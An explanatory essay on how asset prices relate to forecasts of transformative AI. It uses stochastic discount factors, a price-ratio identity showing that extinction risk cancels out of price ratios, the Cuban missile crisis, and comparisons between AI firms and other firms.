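# Selection effects in market-implied forecasts of AI outcomes

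## What does an asset price say about the future?

A market-implied forecast is a probability or an expected value inferred from the price of a traded claim. Central banks routinely make such forecasts. The Minneapolis Fed's *Current and Historical Market-Based Probabilities*, for instance, uses option prices to estimate the chance that the S&P 500 will rise by 20 percent over the coming year. Economists have also used share prices, bond yields and the prices of betting contracts as evidence about when very powerful AI will arrive and whether people will keep control of it.

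Asset prices can be hard to read as forecasts because the value of a financial claim depends on both how likely it is to pay and how much the money will matter to whoever receives it. For most forecasts, how much the money matters hardly varies between outcomes. For AI it might vary enormously, since the technology could leave people poor, very rich, or dead.

### From a price to a probability

Suppose a contract pays 1 dollar on a fixed date if some event has happened by then, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 20 cents, the probability traders assign to the event is often close to 20 percent. Reading the price this way assumes that a dollar on the payment date is worth as much as a dollar now, and that a dollar is worth the same to its owner whether or not the event happens. Anyone can correct for the first assumption by looking up the price of a safe bond that matures on the same date,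 but the second is harder to correct for.

Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the opening chapter of his textbook on asset pricing, derives the general rule from the choice of a single investor. The investor can buy a little more of a claim at price $p$. Paying for it means consuming less today, which costs $p$ times $u'(c_0)$, the satisfaction that one more unit of consumption would bring today (its marginal utility). Later the claim pays $x$, and each unit of $x$ brings the marginal utility of consumption at that time, $u'(c_1)$, scaled down by a factor $\beta$ for impatience. The investor goes on buying until the cost equals the expected gain:

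$$p\,u'(c_0) = E[\beta\,u'(c_1)\,x]$$

Dividing both sides by $u'(c_0)$ gives the rule on which everything else here depends:

$$p = E[m\,x], \qquad m = \beta\,\frac{u'(c_1)}{u'(c_0)}$$

Economists call $m$ the stochastic discount factor, or SDF. It is the value today, per unit of probability, of one unit of consumption delivered in a given future, and "stochastic" means only that it varies across futures. The price of a claim is the sum, over all possible futures, of probability times SDF times payoff. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) start from the same rule in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* and note that it holds whenever prices allow no free profits, even in incomplete markets, where investors cannot trade every risk. In incomplete markets, though, more than one SDF may fit the same prices.

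The SDF is low in rich futures and high in poor ones, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty. This is commonly modeled as $m = \beta\,(c_1/c_0)^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly extra money loses its value. With $\gamma = 1$, doubling consumption halves the SDF; with $\gamma = 2$, it cuts the SDF to a quarter. Halving consumption raises the SDF by the same factors. Insurance is an everyday example. As Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015) point out in *Market-Based Probabilities*, a household may pay a good deal to insure against a flood it thinks very unlikely, because the payout would come when the household needed it most.

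Suppose everyone's consumption will either double or stay the same, and investors give the doubling a 40 percent chance. For simplicity, we set $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ and ignore inflation.

| | Consumption doubles | Consumption unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world probability | 40% | 60% |
| SDF | 0.5 | 1 |
| Price of a claim to 1 dollar | $0.20 | $0.60 |
| Risk-neutral probability | 25% | 75% |

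The top row shows the real-world probabilities, which are how likely investors think each future is, though they may be wrong. Buying both claims guarantees a dollar, so a safe bond that pays a dollar must cost 80 cents. Dividing each claim's price by 0.80 gives the bottom row, the risk-neutral probabilities. They are called risk-neutral because they are the beliefs that would justify the prices if investors did not care about risk. So our 20-cent contract could well be on an event that traders think is 40 percent likely, and correcting for the interest rate only moves the naive reading from 20 to 25 percent.

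The error can run the other way. Replace the doubling with a disaster that halves consumption, and let investors give it 10 percent. The SDF in the disaster is 2, so the claim again costs 20 cents. The safe bond now costs 1.10 dollars, and the risk-neutral probability is about 18 percent, nearly twice what anyone believes. For two outcomes the conversion is easiest in odds:

$$\text{real-world odds} = \text{risk-neutral odds} \times \frac{m_{\text{no event}}}{m_{\text{event}}}$$

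The same adjustment applies to shares and other assets with many possible payoffs. Cochrane rewrites the rule as $p = E(x)/R^f + \mathrm{cov}(m,x)$, where $R^f$ is the return on safe lending, including the repaid principal. The first term is the expected payoff discounted at the safe rate. The second adjusts for whether the payoff tends to come when people are rich or poor. In the table, the first term is 0.32 and the second is −0.12, because that claim pays out exactly when people are rich. Shares also mostly pay well in good times, so they tend to sell for less than their discounted expected payoff.

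Whether the gap between the two probabilities is a defect depends on what the risk-neutral probability is used for. Feldman and colleagues, writing for the Minneapolis Fed, recommend risk-neutral probabilities to policymakers because, they argue, a policymaker should care more about futures in which resources are scarce. They concede to their critics that these probabilities may not forecast very reliably, but reply that they never meant them as forecasts. That weakness matters to a forecaster. D'Amico, a Chicago Fed economist who studied what interest-rate futures imply about the central bank's next moves, sides with the critics. She told MNI, a financial news service, that nobody should take the raw quotes at face value, since they mix expectations with a premium for risk. If correcting for that premium is worthwhile when forecasting the Fed's next quarter-point move, it is surely needed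 when forecasting AI outcomes.

### The AI scenarios

Andrews and Farboodi define transformative AI as AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through what people consume or through the risk to human existence. This definition covers both good and bad outcomes, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) separate in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They define aligned AI as AI that pushes growth in world output above 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the usual pace, and unaligned AI as AI that causes human extinction. They call the numbers rough approximations. For most purposes, it is enough to say that aligned AI does what people intend and speeds up growth, while unaligned AI does not do what people intend and, in the extreme case, causes extinction. The choice of definition still matters for claims about whether investors believe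 in transformative AI, because an investor could be confident that AI will have a large and lasting effect on living standards but consider 30 percent growth very unlikely.

Asset prices weight each scenario's payoffs by its SDF. Ten years of 30 percent growth multiplies consumption by almost 14, against about 1.2 for ten years at 2 percent. If everyone shares in the gains and $\gamma = 1$, a dollar in the aligned future is worth about one eleventh of a dollar in the ordinary one. If investors gave that future a 20 percent chance, prices would imply a risk-neutral probability of only about 2 percent, or 0.2 percent with $\gamma = 2$. The exact figures are unreliable because they assume that the boom starts at once and reaches everybody, but the distortion is far larger than in a bet on an ordinary recession.

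The effect of unaligned AI on the stochastic discount factor (SDF) depends more on the outcome. The SDF is high in a catastrophe that people survive in poverty, so prices overstate the probability of that catastrophe. It is zero after extinction, because nobody is left to spend the payment.

### Why ask the market at all?

The case for consulting asset prices rests on the efficient-market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect the information available to traders. If an asset were too cheap given what a trader knew, that trader could profit by buying it, and the buying would push the price up until the bargain was gone. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish treat this hypothesis as a reasonable starting assumption rather than a law. They estimate that if investors were overlooking the imminent arrival of advanced AI, easily $1 trillion would be at stake in the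 US government bond market alone.

AI forecasters have a particular reason to want market prices as a check, because their other methods are limited. The usual outside view, which is based on how often similar things have happened before, offers little guidance about unprecedented developments. Detailed models of how AI will develop give results that depend heavily on the modeller. Experts also disagree. In one survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist after 2070. Prices at least come from people who lose money when they are wrong. They can also differ from what the people closest to the technology expect. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not shown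 up in interest rates.

Markets have a decent record on ordinary questions. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Researchers Find Prediction Markets Deliver Forecasting Value*, a Federal Reserve staff paper found that prediction markets, where people trade contracts on events, forecast headline inflation with significantly smaller errors than the Bloomberg consensus of professional forecasters, and did about as well on core inflation and unemployment. This result doesn't carry over well to bets on transformative AI, which lack two features of inflation bets. Inflation figures come out every month, so traders quickly learn whether they were right, and a dollar is worth about the same to its owner whichever way the figure turns out.

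Market efficiency and the pricing rule are separate assumptions. Even if prices reflect all available information, a reader needs the right pricing rule to infer that information from them. In the two-future example above, the market is perfectly efficient and every trader puts the probability at 40 percent, yet the naive reading is still wrong by half. The profit motive that makes markets efficient is also weaker in the AI case, because a trader has less reason to correct a price if the winnings will arrive when money has lost most of its use.

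### Three kinds of selection

A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when the thing being studied affects which observations we see. For example, an estimate of the average return on investment funds will be too high if it includes only funds that still exist, because the worst ones have closed. Adding more data from surviving funds will not correct the error. Three such effects apply to market forecasts of AI.

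One selection effect comes from how prices weight possible futures. Each future's weight is proportional to its probability times its stochastic discount factor (SDF), so a future in which money is nearly useless barely affects the price, and one in which money is very scarce affects it more than its probability warrants. A future with an SDF of zero adds nothing to the price of any claim.

Selection also affects which firms and investors a price reflects. Private AI companies have no public share price, so forecasters have to watch related listed firms instead. Andrews and Farboodi wanted a share that would respond to many kinds of AI news and chose Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the leading laboratories. Chow and colleagues suggest thinking of asset prices, crudely, as an average of investors' views weighted by wealth. But the investors who set the price of safe bonds may not be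 the ones who set the price of shares, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss how AI might make the bond investors poorer while the economy as a whole grows richer. Economists call such a loss "displacement". A displaced investor's SDF would be high during a boom, the reverse of the calculation above.

Thin trading makes this worse for extreme outcomes. Feldman and colleagues admit that few people trade the options that pay off only after very large price moves, so the bank extrapolates to fill in the far ends of its probability distributions. The AI scenarios lie in those far ends, which Feldman and colleagues say are usually what policymakers most want to know about.

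The remaining selection effect distorts track records. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of human extinction by some date at 1 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If humanity survives, the forecasters score 0.0001 and 0.04. If it does not, nobody is left to compute a score. The lower forecast therefore wins whenever anyone is around to check, even if the true risk was 20 percent or more. Traders' forecasts have the same problem, because no one can look back over a series of extinctions and check whether market prices had adequately reflected the risk. Any trust in prices on this question has to come from the theory or from their record on other questions.

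Investors' beliefs are hard to recover from prices, and even if they could be read directly, the track-record problem would remain. A risk-neutral probability of 25 percent is consistent with investors who think an event has a 25 percent chance and expect a dollar to be equally valuable whether or not it happens. It is also consistent with investors who put the chance at 40 percent and expect the event to make a dollar half as valuable as it would otherwise be, or at 14 percent and expect it to make a dollar twice as valuable. Economists call this an identification problem because several sets of beliefs can fit the same prices, and a single price is almost never enough to determine which set investors hold. Extra prices help, as do assumptions about who is trading and what they stand to gain or lose, but interpreting any price still means asking which beliefs about AI and the value of money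 are compatible with it.

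## What does a price leave out if money would be worthless in some futures?

Money is worthless after human extinction, so a claim that pays only in that event should cost nothing today, however likely people think extinction is. The risk of extinction also lowers the value of ordinary shares and bonds, because nobody may be left to spend their payments. In a section titled "Could the SDF Equal Zero?", Andrews and Farboodi show that this risk lowers the prices of any two claims with the same payment date by the same proportion. We therefore can't infer the probability of extinction from the ratio of those prices, although each price depends on it.

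### Can a dollar be worth exactly nothing?

Finance textbooks normally assume that the SDF is above zero in every future. If it were zero in one of them, a claim that paid a million dollars in that future and nothing in any other would be free. Traders would normally take such a claim, but they would have no reason to if the money arrived after everyone had died. Andrews and Farboodi therefore require only that the SDF never be negative, and they explicitly assume that human investors put no value on payouts that arrive after humanity is gone. A future is payoff-relevant if the SDF is above zero in it, meaning that investors still value being paid.

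The usual formula for the SDF gives absurd results if extinction is treated as a very deep depression. With $\gamma = 1$, the SDF is 10 if consumption falls to a tenth and 1,000 if it falls to a thousandth. The formula would therefore imply that investors are desperate to own assets that pay out after extinction. It fails because a dollar becomes more useful to people as they get poorer, but only while they are alive. Finer (2021) ran into a version of this problem in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, a dissertation on how markets responded to the Cuban missile crisis. He was modeling investors who might die in a nuclear war, and he had to set up the model so that the risk of death did not perversely make them save more.

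### The price-ratio identity

Take two claims that pay on the same future date. One pays $x$ and the other pays $y$, and both amounts can differ from one future to another. By the pricing rule, the first claim costs $V(x) = E[m\,x]$. That average splits into the futures where the SDF is above zero and the futures where it is zero. The vertical bar below means "given that":

$$V(x) = P(m>0)\,E[m\,x \mid m>0] + P(m=0)\,E[m\,x \mid m=0]$$

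In the last term $m$ is zero, so the term vanishes whatever the claim pays:

$$V(x) = P(m>0)\,E[m\,x \mid m>0]$$

The same steps give the price of the claim that pays $y$. Dividing one price by the other leaves

$$\frac{V(x)}{V(y)} = \frac{E[m\,x \mid m>0]}{E[m\,y \mid m>0]}$$

The probability that money will still matter, $P(m>0)$, is a factor in both prices, so it cancels in their ratio. The ratio depends only on investors' beliefs about payoff-relevant futures: how likely each one is given that one of them happens, how much a dollar would be worth there, and what each claim would pay. The derivation uses only the pricing rule, so it also holds in incomplete markets.

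### An example with three futures

Suppose an AI firm's share and a safe bond each make one payment on the same date, and the bond pays 1. Investors see three possible futures, with these illustrative numbers.

| | Ordinary future | Aligned AI | Extinction | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world probability | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| SDF | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | |
| The AI firm pays | 100 | 500 | any amount | |
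| Contribution to the share price | 70 | 25 | 0 | 95 |
| Contribution to the bond price | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.75 |

The share costs as much as 126.7 bonds. Now suppose investors raise the probability of extinction to 40 percent but still think that the ordinary future and aligned AI have relative odds of 7 to 2. The probabilities of those two futures fall to 46.7 and 13.3 percent, the share price falls to 63.3, and the bond price falls to 0.50. Both prices have fallen by a third because the chance that money will matter has fallen by a third, from 90 to 60 percent, so the share still costs as much as 126.7 bonds.

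The risk-neutral probabilities don't change either. Before and after the scare, they are 93.3 percent for the ordinary future, 6.7 percent for aligned AI and zero for extinction. A forecaster could add more claims with the same payment date, and all the ratios between their prices would be the same at 10 percent extinction risk as at 40 percent. Andrews and Farboodi apply this identity in reverse to pairs of Treasury bonds. They reason that if the ratio between two prices changes, something other than the chance of a worthless dollar must have changed.

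The individual prices do react, and Chow and colleagues explain why. People who doubt they will live to spend their savings have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher returns. If the payments in the example are ten years away, the bond's annual yield rises from 2.9 to 7.2 percent. But we can't tell the cause from the fall in both prices alone. If investors had grown more impatient, and valued a dollar a third less in every future, the share would also have fallen to 63.3 and the bond to 0.50.

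### When the probability cancels and when it doesn't

Commentators on nuclear war have debated the same point without the algebra. A 2017 blog post at Econlib treats stock prices as relative prices, and its author doesn't see why an apocalypse that destroyed everything would change the price of one asset relative to another. A writer named Berezin, quoted in Daily Maverick, went further and argued that investors should largely ignore existential risk from a purely financial perspective, because the composition of a portfolio is irrelevant once a missile is on its way. Daily Maverick replied that a war that would wipe out the value of stocks surely matters for their proper price beforehand.

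In the example, extinction risk lowers the value of both the share and the bond by a third, so Berezin is right about the choice between them but wrong about how much to pay for either. An investor who kept paying 95 for the share after the scare would be paying 50% more than it was worth.

The argument at Econlib also needs a restriction, because it compares shares with assets such as cash. The owner of cash can spend it immediately, while a share pays out over decades. The probability that money still matters cancels only if both claims pay on the same date, because otherwise it differs between them. Suppose extinction has a steady 1 percent chance of happening each year. Money then has about a 90 percent chance of still mattering in ten years and a 74 percent chance in thirty. Compared with a world without that risk, a thirty-year bond loses about 18 percent of its value relative to a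 ten-year bond. A share pays on many dates, so the probability cancels only roughly when someone compares a share with a single bond, or a firm whose profits lie far ahead with one that pays out most of its profits soon.

The cancellation also requires investors to keep the same relative odds on the payoff-relevant futures, and to expect the same payoffs and SDFs in them. Suppose the extra 30 points of extinction risk come entirely out of the ordinary future, which leaves 40 percent on ordinary, 20 percent on aligned AI and 40 percent on extinction. The share now costs 65, the bond costs 0.45, and the ratio rises to 144.4. The ratio rises because aligned AI makes up more of the futures in which anyone can spend the money, even though investors think it no more likely than before. If investors had instead become optimistic and put 60 percent on ordinary, 30 percent on aligned AI and 10 percent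 on extinction, the share would cost 97.5, the bond would cost 0.675, and the ratio would again be 144.4.

Real news about AI probably shifts these relative odds quite often, since the same technical advance could make both a boom and a catastrophe more likely. In a simplified model, Andrews and Farboodi assume that AI's effect on growth is independent of when an extreme outcome arrives, but they concede that one might expect more effective AI to bring that outcome closer.

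Some side effects of fear don't affect the identity. If frightened people spend more today, the marginal utility of consumption today falls. Since this is the denominator of every SDF, every SDF rises by the same factor, which cancels. But if frightened governments restrict AI firms, the firm's payoff changes in the futures where people survive, and this changes the ratio.

### Hard cases

Extinction is the clearest example of a future that drops out of price ratios. When investors give more probability to another extreme future, one where the SDF is above zero and the bond pays in full, the ratio moves toward what the firm would pay in that future. The bond price rises if the SDF there is higher than the current bond price and falls if it is lower.

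The table below keeps the ordinary future at 70 percent and aligned AI at 20 percent, and changes what happens in the remaining 10 percent. With $\gamma = 1$, an SDF of 2 means that people lose half their consumption.

| The remaining 10 percent | SDF | Share pays | Bond pays | Share price | Bond price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | any amount | any amount | 95 | 0.75 | 126.7 |
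| Post-scarcity | 0 | any amount | any amount | 95 | 0.75 | 126.7 |
| Disempowerment, property intact | 2 | 100 | 1 | 115 | 0.95 | 121.1 |
| Expropriation of shares and bonds | 2 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 0.75 | 126.7 |
| Expropriation of shares only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 95 | 0.95 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary disaster | 2 | 50 | 1 | 105 | 0.95 | 110.5 |

**Post-scarcity.** Andrews and Farboodi point out that the SDF could also be zero in an economy so rich that everybody can consume without limit. In their formal model, asset holdings stop affecting anyone's wellbeing after a certain date, and prices are the same whether that date brings an existential disaster or infinite consumption. This is a serious problem for anyone using prices to predict whether AI will go well, because even if they could recover the total probability that money becomes worthless, they would not know how to divide it between the two outcomes.

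Unlike true abundance, near-abundance can still affect the share price. Suppose consumption rises a thousandfold, so that with $\gamma = 1$ the SDF is 0.001, and the AI firm pays 100,000. The SDF times the payoff is then 100, as much as in the ordinary future. Giving this future the remaining 10 percent would add 10 to the share price and almost nothing to the bond price, and the ratio would be about 140. With $\gamma = 2$, the SDF would be one millionth, and the future would add only a cent to the share price. Whether a very rich future drops out therefore depends on whether the usefulness of money falls faster than the firm's profits grow, while extinction drops out regardless of how much the firm would have earned.

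People might lose control of the world to AI systems but stay alive and keep their property. Money would still have value in such a future, so prices reflect that future, and may weight it heavily if people in it are poor. This matters when comparing prices with surveys. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question combines extinction, which drops out of price ratios, with disempowerment, which generally does not, so no price could confirm or contradict the answer.

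If AI systems or a government seized both shares and bonds, the survivors might be desperate for money, and the SDF would be high. But neither claim would pay them anything. An SDF of 2 times a payoff of 0 is 0, so today's prices would be the same as under extinction. The identity removes futures with an SDF of zero, but more generally a future drops out of the comparison whenever neither claim delivers anything its owner can use, because the owner is dead, already has everything, or has had the money taken. If the new rulers honored bonds and seized only shares, the ratio would fall to 100.

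**Bequests.** Investors who expect to die may still care about money that goes to their children. Finer handles this by multiplying payments after a nuclear war by

$$1 - \pi(1-\theta)$$

where $\pi$ is the investor's chance of dying in the war and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is how much a payment to surviving heirs is worth compared with a payment to the investor. He sets $\pi$ at one half, based on surveys from the time. Payments then keep half their value if investors care nothing for their heirs and all of it if they care about heirs as much as themselves. In an extinction $\pi$ is 1, and there are no surviving heirs, so $\theta$ is 0 and nothing is left. An AI catastrophe with even a few million survivors would be a different case, because some investors would expect their heirs to be among them.

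**Ordinary disasters.** Economists have studied for decades how wars and depressions affect asset prices, and it would be natural to apply their results to AI. Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added unlikely crashes to a standard asset-pricing model and found that it could then explain why shares earn so much more than safe assets. Barro, in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, used the world wars and the Great Depression to estimate the odds of such disasters. He argues that they help explain low returns on safe assets in general, and low expected real interest rates in the United States during major wars such as World War II. Safe assets still pay in these disasters, when people badly need the money, so investors accept a low return to own them.

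Fear of extinction lowers the bond price, whereas fear of an ordinary disaster raises it. In the example, increasing the probability of an ordinary disaster from 10 to 40 percent, while reducing the probabilities of the other futures proportionally, raises the bond price from 0.95 to 1.30. The same increase in extinction risk lowered it from 0.75 to 0.50. A forecaster who modeled AI extinction as an especially severe Great Depression would wrongly expect bond prices to rise with the risk.

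Past disasters also have the track-record problem, since all of them left people alive to record them. Finer warns that economists may draw wrong conclusions if they use the distribution of past disasters as the distribution of possible ones.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The threat of nuclear war is the closest thing to a historical test. On the evening of October 22, 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba, and said he would not shrink from the risk of nuclear war to have the missiles removed. On the next trading day, according to Finer, US shares fell by 2.63 percent. They had fallen by 6.95 percent on a single day that May. The yield on four-week Treasury bills fell by about 0.005 percentage points.

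Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, find a statistically significant break in US share prices on October 23, but they think the market's moves don't match how extreme the danger was. Looking only at the worst 1 percent of returns, they find that rising US uncertainty significantly hurt the US, Canadian and Mexican markets. They suggest that investors thought nuclear war was very unlikely and had already lived with the threat for years.

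Ferguson, whose 2008 study Finer discusses, thought that investors either could not grasp the scale of the destruction or saw no point in acting on it. The price-ratio identity makes the second explanation more precise. An investor who feared total annihilation had no reason to swap one long-term claim for another, but did have a reason to swap long-term claims for goods today. The identity therefore can't explain why the whole market fell so little. If investors had suddenly seen an extra 10 percent chance that nobody would survive the month, shares should have fallen by about 10 percent.

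Treasury bills provide an even sharper test. An extra 1 percent chance that everyone would die within four weeks should cut the price of a four-week bill by 1 percent, which would add about 13 percentage points to its annualized yield. The actual yield fell slightly. The simplest reading is that investors saw almost no added risk of imminent extinction, but fear of a war with survivors could also have made safe payments more valuable and hidden part of the effect. Finer also allows that the government might not have fully repaid its bills after a war, and that a sense of duty may have led investors to treat government debt as safer than it was.

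Behavior outside the markets hints that some people did put less weight on the future during the Cuban missile crisis. Burdekin and Siklos cite research by Raschky and Wang, who found that births rose nine months later in states closer to Cuba and interpret this as a response to a higher risk of dying.

Comparing firms with each other is more informative. Finer collected the headquarters locations of 601 listed companies and used the ten most populous metropolitan areas as a stand-in for likely Soviet targets, because both government war planners and the public saw them that way. After he adjusted for industry and the usual drivers of share returns, shares of firms based in those areas returned 0.73 percentage points less than those of other firms on October 23. The gap was 0.99 points among the larger half of firms, and it closed as the crisis eased. When he randomly reassigned firms to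 the target areas 1,000 times, he rarely got a gap as large. However, firms in a group of less populous states with major military sites, which planners also expected to be hit hard, did not do unusually badly. There were only ten such firms, so this could easily be chance.

If the gap is real, fear of extinction is a poor explanation for it. Extinction would make a company in Manhattan and one in rural Ohio equally worthless, so a higher chance of it would have lowered both share prices in roughly the same proportion. The gap makes sense if investors were thinking about a war that would destroy some firms and leave others able to pay their surviving shareholders. The surveys that Finer collected fit this reading. Most Americans put their own odds of surviving a nuclear war at no better than even, yet in a 1963 survey a majority thought the country could recover. So the crisis is evidence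 that investors can price a catastrophe they have never seen, as long as they expect some shareholders to be paid afterward. It tells us very little about how they would price extinction, because most of them did not think they were facing it.

We also can't easily tell whether investors reacted strongly enough even to the war they did expect. Finer used surveys and the history of earlier crises to estimate that people gave a typical nuclear crisis a 9 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. He found that this belief fit the small market moves only if investors disliked risk less than economists usually assume. He estimated a risk-aversion coefficient, which plays much the same role as $\gamma$, of 2.00 if the war halved survivors' consumption and 1.41 if it cut consumption by 90 percent. Other prominent work on rare disasters uses values from 3 to 6. Either investors underreacted, or they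 were less averse to risk than economists thought, or the surveys are a bad guide to the beliefs of the people who set prices. Burdekin and Siklos cite polling that put the perceived danger of war at only 5 percent, but the poll dates from February 1963, after the crisis had ended.

Part of the reaction may also have come before October 1962, so a study of that month would miss it. In Finer's model, shares lose about 4.6 percent when superpower relations go from good to tense, over 70 percent more than when tension turns into a crisis. Likewise, share prices might move little on the day of an alarming AI announcement if investors had already been worrying about AI for years.

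Burdekin and Siklos compare 1962 with 1940, when France and Poland essentially faced extinction as sovereign nations. The main share indices in both countries had fallen less than 25 percent from their earlier peaks. For AI, the comparison is useful mainly as a case of disempowerment, since French and Polish investors could expect to lose their governments and perhaps their property but had some hope of living to spend whatever they kept.

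## What can the share prices of AI firms reveal about aligned and unaligned AI?

An AI firm's share price depends on how likely investors think transformative AI is and how likely they think it is to go well. Hope of a boom raises the price and fear of extinction lowers it. News of a technical advance can strengthen both, so the price might hardly move even when investors completely change their minds about AI.

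### One price, many beliefs

In the three-future example, the AI firm pays 100 in the ordinary future and 500 under aligned AI. A dollar is worth only a quarter as much under aligned AI, so the 500 counts as 125. Let $T$ be the probability that investors give to transformative AI, and $u$ the share of that probability that ends in extinction. The share price is then

$$100(1-T) + 125\,T(1-u) = 100 + T(25 - 125u)$$

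If $u$ is 20 percent, the last bracket is zero. The share then costs 100 whether investors think transformative AI is impossible or certain, because the chance of a boom adds exactly as much value as the chance of extinction removes.

| Chance of transformative AI | No extinction risk | 10% of it ends in extinction | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 102.5 | 101.3 | 100 | 96.3 |
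| 50% | 112.5 | 106.3 | 100 | 81.3 |
| 90% | 122.5 | 111.3 | 100 | 66.3 |

A flat price is therefore compatible both with investors who have never thought about AI and with investors who think about it constantly. A low price is almost as ambiguous. Investors could set a price of 95 because they see a 5 percent chance of an AI that is sure to kill everyone, or because they are certain that transformative AI is coming and see a 24 percent chance that it kills everyone. So a forecaster can't conclude from weak AI shares that investors expect AI to disappoint.

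A high price rules out more beliefs but still leaves a wide range. If the share costs 105, investors must give transformative AI at least a 20 percent chance, and must put the chance of extinction if it arrives at no more than 16 percent. A price rise is also ambiguous. The share could go from 100 to 105 because investors who had dismissed transformative AI now see a 20 percent chance of a safe version, or because investors who already gave it a 40 percent chance have halved their estimate of $u$ from 20 to 10 percent after good news about safety. A forecaster who treated both rises as news about timelines would be wrong in the second case.

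Even these limited conclusions depend on numbers we made up. The price stays flat at $u$ = 20 percent only because the aligned payoff counts as 125. If the firm would pay 1,000 under aligned AI, the payoff would count as 250, and the price would rise with $T$ as long as $u$ was below 60 percent. If money lost its usefulness faster, so that $\gamma$ was 2 instead of 1, the original 500 would count as only 31, and the price would fall as $T$ rose even if nobody feared extinction. To infer investors' beliefs from the share price, a forecaster first has to know, for an economy nobody has seen, both what money would be worth and what the firm would earn.

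### Profits against discounting

The example has a single payment date, but a real share pays dividends for decades. Faster growth makes those dividends larger, but it also lowers the SDF. We can work out which effect is stronger in a simple case.

Suppose that consumption and dividends both grow at a steady rate $g$ forever. With the usual formula, the SDF for a payment one year from now is $\beta(1+g)^{-\gamma}$. Next year's dividend is $(1+g)$ times today's. Multiplying the two gives the present value of next year's dividend, per dollar of today's:

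$$x = \beta(1+g)^{1-\gamma}$$

The dividend two years from now is worth $x^2$, the one after that $x^3$, and so on. As long as $x$ is below 1, adding them all up gives

$$\frac{\text{price}}{\text{dividend}} = x + x^2 + x^3 + \dots = \frac{x}{1-x}$$

The table sets $\beta$ at 0.96.

| Growth per year | $\gamma$ = 0.5 | $\gamma$ = 1 | $\gamma$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31.8 | 24 | 16.0 |
| 5% | 60.4 | 24 | 10.7 |
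| 10% | no finite price | 24 | 6.9 |

With $\gamma$ = 2, news that growth will be 10 percent instead of 2 percent cuts the share price by more than half, although every future dividend will be larger. The return investors demand on safe lending rises from about 8 to 26 percent, so the discount rate rises roughly twice as much as growth. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, the discount rate rises less than growth, and at 10 percent growth the sum of the discounted dividends is infinite.

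The effect of faster growth on share prices changes sign at $\gamma$ = 1. Economists often express this in terms of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people postpone spending when saving pays better. In this model the elasticity is $1/\gamma$, so faster growth lowers share prices when the elasticity is below one. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to their essay on markets and AI, say instead that prices fall when the elasticity is greater than one. This looks like a slip in the wording, and it doesn't affect their broader point that AI could move share prices in either direction. They also cite an argument by Cochrane that growth lowers prices in the realistic case.

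A more elaborate model confirms that the dividing line is an elasticity of one. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use preferences that separate the elasticity from risk aversion, whereas the simple formula uses $\gamma$ for both. When they set the elasticity at one, a claim to all future consumption costs 49.5 times current consumption with or without an AI boom, at every level of risk aversion they try. If investors really had such preferences, we could not infer from the valuation of a claim on the whole economy whether they expected an AI boom.

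The discount rate for shares also includes a risk premium, which AI could change. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models an economy in which the safe interest rate falls to almost zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, while the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent. In that economy, low interest rates would not rule out the possibility that discounting was holding share prices down.

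An AI firm might do much better than the average firm. In the column for $\gamma$ = 2, the firm's share price would stay the same when growth rises from 2 to 10 percent if its dividends also jumped immediately to 2.3 times their old level. So an unchanged share price could mean that investors expect both profits to more than double and economic growth to rise sharply.

### Comparing firms with each other

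Chow and colleagues think that inferring AI timelines from share prices is "simply futile". Besides the problems of extinction and discounting, they argue that shareholders might never receive the profits from aligned AI, and that the firm that develops it might not be listed on any stock exchange.

Matthew Barnett, whose tweet about chip stocks was linked as an example of the practice, replied in the comments in October 2023. He weakly agreed with practically all the arguments but thought the conclusion went too far. In his view, prices only make sense relative to one another, so the useful question is whether chip makers' shares rise relative to the rest of the market. If investors began to expect explosive growth soon, they would probably also expect chip makers to be more profitable than the average firm. Chip makers are mostly listed, and private competitors would struggle to replace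 them.

The three-future example partly supports him. If our AI firm is a chip maker, we can compare it with a supermarket chain that pays 100 in the ordinary future and 200 under aligned AI.

| Chance of transformative AI | Share of it that ends in extinction | Chip maker | Supermarket | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 100 | 82 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 20% | 100 | 70 | 1.43 |
| 44% | 0% | 111 | 78 | 1.43 |
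| 80% | 80% | 40 | 28 | 1.43 |

When the chance of transformative AI rises from 30 to 50 percent in the first two rows, the chip maker's share price stays the same but the supermarket's falls, so the ratio between them rises. A forecaster who watched both shares would notice a change that they would miss by watching only the chip maker's. The comparison also helps with discounting, because a higher discount rate lowers both prices but leaves their ratio unchanged if the two firms' payments have the same timing.

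However, the ratio is also 1.43 in the last two rows, where investors hold very different views about whether humanity will survive. Extinction risk cancels out of this ratio, just as it did for the share and the bond. Barnett's method can therefore detect that investors think aligned AI has become more likely relative to business as usual, but not what they think about unaligned AI.

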